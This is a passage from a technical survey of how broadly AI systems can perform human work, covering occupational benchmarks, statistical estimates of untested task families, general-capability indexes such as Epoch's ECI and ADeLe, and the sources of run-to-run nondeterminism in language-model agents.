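On ORQA, the best models scored around 78% to 80% on healthcare practitioners' questions but only 36% to 43% on office and administrative ones. GPT-5.4 answered no questions correctly for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. Some of these zeros could be due to chance, because ORQA averages only about four questions per occupation. With four questions each, a model with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly would miss all four in about three of the 116 occupations (116 × 0.4⁴). The questions also test whether a model knows the rules of an occupation, which is only part of doing the work.

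The Open Source Economic Index shows that a large number of test scenarios doesn't guarantee breadth. Its capability test has almost 5,000 scenarios, but they come from only 130 O\*NET tasks in nine occupations. The researchers picked occupations that appeared often in chatbot logs and for which they could find enough software tools. They used one model, Kimi-k2.5, to write the scenarios, simulate the tools and take the test, so the scenarios may leave out situations that the model wouldn't generate. Kimi-k2.5 made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow.

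JobBench, which the Stanford SALT Lab announced in May 2026, covers work that professionals say they want to delegate to AI. This selection makes sense for product development, but it would leave out work that people would rather keep, whether or not AI can do it.

### Thousands of tasks, rated by workers

A study can more easily cover every task if it doesn't require a system to perform them. For *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a language model read all 19,265 task statements in an older version of O\*NET and rated whether a frontier model could do each one to a professional standard. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) draws instead on published articles about AI and work, but doesn't treat them as proof that a system can perform a task. Such ratings are useful for predicting which jobs AI might affect, but they can't replace a measured success rate.

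*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a survey by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a census so far. They started from 18,786 O\*NET task statements and used GPT-4 to pick out those a language model could speed up by at least 10%. That left 11,768, of which they dropped 232 because they couldn't produce enough usable examples. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote short, realistic cases that a model could complete in text. By July 2026, the survey had results for 6,648 statements, about 35% of the original list.

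Five of 41 language models responded to each case. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the five responses from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits but would consider it only minimally sufficient. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, and 27% were 9, which means better than an average worker would produce.

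Mertens and colleagues give a success rate for each of 22 job families, so it is possible to calculate breadth from their results, counting the families equally:

| Success rate required | Job families that reach it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 of 22 |
| 60% | 15 of 22 |
| 70% | 0 of 22 |

Success rates range from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, so almost every family passes at 50% and none at 70%. The survey covers only the parts of installation, maintenance and repair that a model can do in writing, so the 69.0% doesn't include physically repairing a machine. Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, unlike on METR's suite, and the Center for AI Safety found no decline with length on the Remote Labor Index. Both results are further evidence that METR's time horizons don't apply to other work.

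The 60% average applies to written work and excludes the tasks that GPT-4 removed during screening. If language models would fail at all of those tasks, and the tasks still awaiting ratings are like the rated ones, the average for work in general, taken over all O\*NET task statements, would be about 38%.

The survey also pools models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so its results don't describe any single system. The better models had reached about 70% on 90-minute tasks by the end of that period. Each model has about 1,500 ratings on average, spread over 6,648 task statements, so most combinations of model and task have no rating. The cases were short, with no files to open and nobody to consult, and the instructions limited responses to 700 words. Workers chose which tasks to rate from a list for their occupation, so the 6,648 task statements are not a random sample.

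Replacing the workers with AI judges would make a fuller survey much cheaper. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 combinations of model and prompt as judges on 4,501 ratings from the same project. When workers rated two responses to the same case differently, the median judge agreed with them about which was better only 63% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The judges rated anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of responses acceptable, while the workers rated 61.1% acceptable. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge ranked the models correctly but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had passed 6.25%. Since breadth depends on whether a success rate crosses a threshold, a judge that gets only the order right could produce almost any estimate of breadth.

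Even the human ratings are too sparse to compare occupations. Lyu and Thompson split the ratings for each occupation into two halves and checked whether occupations that did well in one half also did well in the other. The reliability estimate was 0.093, on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly consistent averages. Such a low estimate is not surprising, since this subset has at most about 15 ratings per occupation on average. The full survey has many more ratings, but O\*NET also has 923 occupations to divide them among.

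### Estimating the part nobody has tested

A method from ecology can estimate how much work a set of tasks has missed. A survey of the species in a forest always misses some of the rare ones, so ecologists estimate how many it missed from the number of species they saw only once or twice.

Suppose a tester draws 200 tasks at random from all the work people do, sorts them into families, and finds that 30 of the families contain only one task. If the tester then sets aside each of the 200 tasks in turn and treats it as a new draw, the 30 tasks from those families are the only ones whose family doesn't appear among the other 199. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will come from an unseen family is therefore 30 in 200, or 15%.

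The algebra is short. Let w_f be the share of all work that belongs to family f, n the number of tasks drawn, and N₁ the number of families seen exactly once. The expected share of work in unseen families is on the left, and the expected value of N₁/n is on the right:

$$\sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)^{n} \;\approx\; \sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)^{n-1} = \frac{E[N_1]}{n}$$

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − w_f), which is close to 1 for any family that makes up a small share of work.

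A second estimate, which comes from the statistician Anne Chao, gives the number of unseen families. It also uses N₂, the number of families seen exactly twice:

$$N_0 \;\ge\; \frac{N_1^2}{2N_2}$$

If N₂ is 12, there are at least 900/24 = 37.5 unseen families. If all families were equally common and each turned up λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers seen zero times, once and twice (N₀, N₁ and N₂) would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, which gives the formula N₀ = N₁²/(2N₂). In practice some families are much rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missed, so the true number is usually higher.

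With these numbers, the unseen families would each make up about 0.4% of work on average, or less if there are more than 37.5 of them. The 15% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 22% under a standard large-sample formula.

In a census, these estimates would show how much the untested families could change the result. If a system passes in families that make up 50% of all work, and unseen families make up another 15%, its breadth is between 50% and 65%. Narrowing that range would require finding the unseen families and testing the system on them.

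These formulas require random draws from real work. A tester could approximate this by contacting randomly chosen workers at random times and asking what they were doing. Benchmark builders instead choose tasks that they can obtain and score. Work that is hard to score has almost no chance of being selected, so it doesn't appear even once, and the formulas can't detect it. A benchmark with thousands of programming tasks and several from every family it includes would have an N₁ of zero. Good–Turing would then put the unseen share of work at 0%, although *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project page for Wang and colleagues' study, reports that 92.4% of employment lies outside the computer and mathematical domain.

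The appendix to that study uses Chao's method to check whether the samples from each benchmark were large enough. For TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests, about eight tasks gave an estimated domain coverage of 95.4%, but the benchmark reaches only two of the 23 job families. For SWE-bench, the estimate is 80.0%, and the benchmark reaches three. The estimates describe how much of each benchmark's own variety the sample captured, so they don't apply to work the benchmark left out.

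### Counting what a language model knows

Random draws are much easier to get from a language model than from the labor market, because a tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases various models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems. They then checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up.

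They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. The basic Good–Turing approach becomes unstable over so long an extrapolation, so they used a smoothed version:

$$\hat N_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s\,N_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right)$$

Here N_s is the number of theorems named exactly s times, t is 100, and k limits how many counts the formula uses. The last term is the probability of at least s successes in k tries, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success, and it keeps the weights from growing too large. If k is 6, each theorem named once adds about 5.8 to the estimate, and each named twice subtracts about 14. The estimate is therefore quite sensitive to a few rarely named theorems.

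GPT-4o named 702 theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total when unseen theorems were included, at 1,189 against 1,064. The gap between the number of items named and the estimated total varied widely. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases out of an estimated 7,564, while Qwen2.5 7B named 763, which was also its estimated total.

The method suits this problem better than it suits benchmarks, because each query is a fresh draw from the same model. The fit isn't perfect, since a model that lists 20 theorems at once will usually avoid repeats, which makes the answers within a list depend on one another. The estimates also cover only what a model would eventually produce in response to one prompt. A tester could ask a model to list kinds of work in the same way, but the list would contain jobs the model can name, including many it can't do.

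## Can a few general abilities stand in for a census?

A census would be unnecessary if success rates in different task families rose and fell together. Pupils who do well in physics usually do well in chemistry too, so a school can predict one result fairly well from the other. If AI systems are like this, a tester could test a system on a few well-chosen families, estimate its general ability, and predict its success rates in the others.

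There is some evidence that a few general abilities can stand in for a census. When Google released Gemini 3 in 2025, the model ranked first on nineteen varied benchmarks in the company's table of results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes such tables as common, because new models tend to improve at many things at once. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, success rates on written work differed by only about 19 percentage points between the best and worst of 22 job families.

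### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this idea into a formula. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here C_m is the model's capability, its ECI value. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and a_b is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula, but this formula doesn't use human working time. Epoch estimates all three quantities from the benchmark scores, fitting every model and benchmark at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and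 GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 above that difficulty. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, which gives 72%.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch's November 11 newsletter. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. Epoch's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which covers an older model, lists a best score of 173, possibly because Epoch refits the index as new results arrive. For a model scoring 174, the formula predicts 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September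 2024.

Epoch finds that scores predicted from this one number match the actual scores very well, which wouldn't happen if abilities were unrelated. Predictions from a single number would be badly wrong for system A from the opening example, which fails completely in four of its ten families. They would be more accurate for B and C, whose success rates are the same in every family, though a single number, like any average, wouldn't distinguish the two.

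Even if the formula were exactly right, it couldn't predict success in an untested family, because it needs the family's difficulty and slope, which come from test results. A capability of 174 suggests that a system will negotiate better than one at 150, but doesn't show whether either negotiates well. To find out, a tester would have to write negotiation tasks and run at least a few models on them. Predictions could then replace some of the runs for other models, but the tester would still have to pay for the tasks and any human comparison data, which made up most of the estimated cost of a census.

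### More than one dimension

Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability over-simplified, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Such a model does as well on mathematics as a model with a general index of 160 would, but less well on other benchmarks.

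To look for further dimensions, Epoch used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation among models. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weight to several agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

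Even if general capability explains half the variance in models' scores, predictions based on it can be far off. If scores in a task family have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predictions will typically be off by 20 × √0.5, or about 14 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, a system with a predicted score of 75% has about a 36% chance of reaching 80%. Errors this large could change a system's estimated breadth considerably. Some of the unexplained half is probably noise in the benchmark scores, which would make predictions of models' true scores more accurate than this. But Epoch filled in missing scores using models with similar results, which could make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

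Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a system in the deep world would also improve at tasks that nobody had tested or trained it for, while one in the contingent world would improve only where a developer had made the effort.

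Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though that training may also help with other tasks. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question, partly because the models come from different years. Height and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages, but a tall eight-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time.

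A single scale of ability is harder to defend when it includes people as well as models. Most people score nearly perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single index can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. One 2026 analysis fitted four abilities to models and people together: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single index did. But only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the fit settled on one set of abilities only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten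 runs placed the human groups differently.

Researchers often call this uneven pattern "jaggedness", meaning that a system can do some things people find hard and fail at others they find easy. A tester therefore can't guess how hard a task family is for AI from how hard it is for people. But AI models could still differ from one another along a single dimension. They could all score lower on the puzzles than on the science questions, for example, and still rank in the same order on both.

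In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, estimates of general ability based on checkable tasks will increasingly overstate what systems can do on open-ended ones.

### Different domains, different speeds

METR's 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* contains evidence for both sides. METR estimated time horizons from existing benchmark results instead of running new tests. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. On computer use, where a system operates websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving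 software was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

METR also looked at questions about videos but left them out of its main comparison because a video's length was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

The levels are now well out of date, and METR warns that each estimate is rough. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, it had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite. Still, no domain's growth was clearly slower than exponential, which is the pattern a general ability would produce. The differences in level matter just as much for a census. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. Meanwhile, a system could pass in one family and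 fail in another even though its horizons in both were growing at the same rate.

Unequal growth rates are worse for prediction because the gaps change over time. A horizon that doubles every three months, as METR found for contest mathematics, grows 256-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out, so the study doesn't show which rate horizons in those occupations would follow.

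### ADeLe

A tester could avoid some of these problems by estimating a task's difficulty from the task itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, do this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They rate each question on 18 scales by what it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, since combining ten easy sums can make a question difficult. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

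Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, so level 3 means one in a hundred and level 4 one in a thousand. The paper leaves proper calibration to future work, and one of its examples shows why it is needed. In the Sally–Anne test, someone has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be level 4 for modeling other minds, but most children pass the test by about age five.

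GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written rubrics with three example questions for each level. This produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each question and a meeting to discuss large disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o and the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

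Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale. To estimate ability in natural sciences knowledge, for example, they kept only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They grouped these questions by level, calculated each model's success rate at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. A model's ability is the level where its curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on this scale, based on about 3,800 questions.

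An ability estimate depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did, whereas ECI values can shift when Epoch adds new models.

Comparing abilities with demands can also explain scores that seem inconsistent. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The model's abilities on the reasoning scales were between 4 and 5. Both benchmarks are called "mathematical reasoning", but typical GSM8K questions demanded only levels 0 to 2 on those scales, while the OlymMATH ones demanded about 4 and sometimes 5.

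### How well ADeLe predicts unfamiliar tasks

Prediction matters most for a census. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor took a question's 19 ratings and estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these predictors with a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method that averaged numerical representations of the words, both of which worked from the question's text. To imitate unfamiliar work, they withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from the training data.

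They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one that it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does assigning every question the model's average score. The fullest results are in the preprint of the same study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and are averages over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones:

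| What was new to the predictor | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks but do better on new ones, which suggests that they capture something general. For breadth, the predicted probabilities should also be right on average. On withheld benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points. But this figure comes from grouping questions by predicted probability, so a prediction that is too high for one benchmark can cancel out one that is too low for another. The errors for individual task families could be much larger.

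Results became much harder to predict for some models, including the strongest, OpenAI's o1. The AUROC of predictions for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines partly to a shortage of very hard questions and partly to benchmarks with different combinations of demands. The shortage has probably worsened since. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models are far more capable, so they would leave few failures for a predictor to learn from.

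Zhou and colleagues also note that their scales exclude robotics and images and don't fully cover navigation. They add that language models graded these questions well, but that open-ended or many-step tasks may need a better method. Their selection of questions is a greater obstacle for a census. They excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, then dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. A contract negotiation would fail most of these tests. Only around 300 questions counted toward the estimates for modeling other minds.

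Other ability-based schemes make less use of test results or combine them more crudely. The ADeLe Team notes that experts assign models their levels on the OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025. This is simpler and may suit policymakers, but it doesn't yield predictions that can be checked against particular tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a single percentage from ten domains, which has the usual drawbacks of an average.

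### Benchmarks depend on the models they measure

The ADeLe Team also has a more basic objection to inferring abilities from correlations. An ability that every model of a generation has, or that none has, explains none of the differences between them, so a statistical analysis won't find it. Suppose all models fail every task in four of ten task families, and each model has a single success rate across the other six, higher for some models than for others. One dimension would then explain all the variation, but no model could have a breadth above 60%.

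The number of abilities found depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. The ADeLe Team cites two 2023 analyses of language models, one of which found three abilities and the other only one. Epoch's later analysis found two components. Reasoning shows how quickly the number can change. Until 2024, most models couldn't reason at length before answering, so tests of reasoning may not have separated them well. Once some models could, the same tests became much more informative.

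Benchmark builders make this worse by looking for tasks that separate current models. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the ECI formula to explain that a benchmark is most sensitive to models near its own difficulty. An extra point of capability raises the expected score, p, by about a × p(1 − p). On ARC-AGI, that is about 5 percentage points for a model with an ECI score of 145 but only 0.05 for one at 174. Testers have good reason to replace a benchmark that models have mastered, and Epoch AI aims to collect ones they haven't yet mastered. Zhou and colleagues likewise discarded benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%.

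These choices are sensible for ranking models, but they distort a count of what models can do. Leaving out task families that every model has mastered makes breadth look too low, while leaving out those that every model fails makes it look too high. METR thinks benchmarks may also favor domains that are about to see progress, which could affect how fast capability appears to grow. Epoch suspects a bias toward tests on which the best models do badly, because those attract attention. Nobody knows how these effects balance out across all work.

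ADeLe's fixed scales remove part of this dependence, because adding a new model doesn't change the estimated abilities of the others. But the scales don't make the questions representative. ADeLe's predictions for withheld benchmarks do test generalization, but all 20 benchmarks passed the same selection rules.

### A test on held-out families

General abilities are useful for ranking systems and perhaps for estimating results in task families similar to those already tested. They can't replace a census until someone shows that they also predict success in work unlike any benchmark.

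Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers included in training. EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, could be a candidate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggle to do this. Low scores wouldn't disprove a general ability, since the game might just be hard. It would be more useful to check whether models with a higher ECI do better at it.

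A single unusual benchmark still couldn't represent all work. For a stronger test, testers would draw 100 task families at random from a list such as O\*NET's computer-based task statements, including many that no benchmark covers. Before running any system on these families, they would publish each system's predicted success rate in every family, based only on the system's general abilities and ratings of the tasks. They would then measure the actual rates. With 25 tasks per family, each tried once, the standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points, so families near the threshold would need more tasks. With 100 tasks per family, it would be at most 5 points. At the $5 a run assumed earlier, that larger test would cost $50,000 per system, plus the cost of writing and scoring the tasks.

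If the predictions put only five of the 100 families on the wrong side of the threshold, the error rate across the full list would probably be between 2% and 11%. That would be accurate enough for many uses, provided the predictions also beat a simple guess. For a system that passes in 90 of the 100 families, predicting success everywhere would be right 90% of the time but would identify none of the failures. The predictions would have to find most of the ten failures, and be as reliable in families without benchmarks as in those with them. If they did this for several systems from different developers, a few ability tests could replace most of a census. If they were consistently too high for work that no benchmark covers, testers would have to measure that work directly.

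## Why do identical runs give different results?

The GPT-5 agent that METR tested solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another, even though the model and the harness stayed the same. Unlike most software, AI agents often give different outputs for the same input, for four reasons: random sampling of words, rounding in the arithmetic, other users' requests on the same server, and changes in the tools and environment. A tester can switch off the random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, but the other causes remain.

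### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The program running the model draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

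Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer service agent whose next token determines which of four actions it takes. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The last column below follows from their probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Chance that two runs act differently |
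|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 68% |

As the temperature falls toward 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs always take the top token instead. A tester can also keep the randomness but make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random-looking numbers. Both methods work only if the scores are the same on every run.

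### Rounding and other users' requests

The scores can change because computers keep a limited number of digits, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that adding the same eight numbers in different orders could give 102 different totals.

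These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one case at temperature 0. At step 280 of an answer, one score came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, the smallest possible change for a number of that size in the 16-bit format used. This reversed the order of the top two tokens, and the rest of the answer came out differently.

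Identical runs give different results mainly because of batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums, which can change the rounding. The text of the other requests doesn't affect the answer. A user can't see or control how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

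Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Results can also vary for reasons other than batch size. Qi and colleagues found that one standard software component gave varying answers even when the server handled a single request at a time. The variation stopped when they disabled that component. Servers also process long prompts in pieces and reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, and both can change the order in which numbers are added.

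Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent rounding errors, because the temperature only affects how the program picks a token once it has the scores. Rounding errors also occur at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that they slightly shift the probabilities the program samples from, though the randomness of sampling makes the shift hard to notice.

### What repeatable output costs

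Thinking Machines Lab solved the batching problem by rewriting the GPU operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the rewritten operations, up from 26. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models, and made sampling above temperature 0 repeatable with a seed (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

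This approach slows every request in the batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When just one needed repeatable output, the server's total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. The paper's alternative generates text at full speed, then checks the tokens of only the requests that need repeatable output and redoes any that don't match.

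Qi and colleagues instead keep the shape of the calculation fixed by padding the batch. This took 5% to 7% longer than normal operation in vLLM, another program for running models. vLLM's own repeatable mode more than doubled the time. But the padding method guarantees repeatable results only when the batch size, hardware and software stay fixed. *CoRun* (2026), which also uses padding, reports 15% to 324% more output than methods that make every operation independent of batch size.

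Even the official repeatable modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two setups each of vLLM and SGLang and checked whether the scores matched to the last bit. Three of the four setups passed every test with one small Llama model, but none did with a small Gemma model. Many mismatches this small would not change any words in the output.

Testers who use a model through a company's online service usually can't choose any of these options. Repeatable output would also be of limited use for measuring reliability. A perfectly repeatable system always succeeds or always fails on a given exact prompt, but the outcome may depend on a near-tie that an extra comma would reverse. LMSYS recommends its repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

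### Tools, timing and environment

An agent also depends on things outside the model, such as websites, databases and files. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't keep a web page from changing or a request from timing out. Temperature 0 can't either. If a search returns a different page, the model's input changes, so even a perfectly repeatable model may give a different answer.

Testers can remove much of this variation by simulating the environment. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed seeds and temperature 0, and most of its results were identical across three runs. Eight of its 33 tasks caused most of the disagreement, and most of those eight depend on the agent's timing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves the temperature at 1 but uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any differences must come from the model. Simulation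 is a good way to find the source of the variation, but it leaves out some of what users of a real system would experience.

Scoring can also vary when the judge is a language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which presents a test of agents that use tools and images, reports a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points in GPT-5.4's success rate across three runs of the whole test. Repeating only the judging, on a fixed set of GPT-5.4's recorded attempts, still gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The judge probably caused a substantial part of the variation, but three repetitions are too few to say exactly how much.

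### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing bugs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much all these causes together affect a benchmark score. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks in which automated tests check each fix. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral.

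Each model worked in two harnesses. One was nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. They tried every combination at the model's recommended temperature and at 0, which made 12 configurations. Ten runs of 500 tasks in each came to 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score over the ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

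| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

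The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature, a difference of 25 tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time. Developers often report improvements of that size after running each agent once, although Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting one dependably takes about nine runs per agent.

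The scores also leave out much of the difference between runs, because an agent may fail a task it solved last time and solve another that it failed. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but would solve only 15.5% of tasks five times in a row.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in any of the six combinations of model and harness. The standard deviation rose in four and stayed the same in two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, typically off by about a quarter, so this doesn't prove that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

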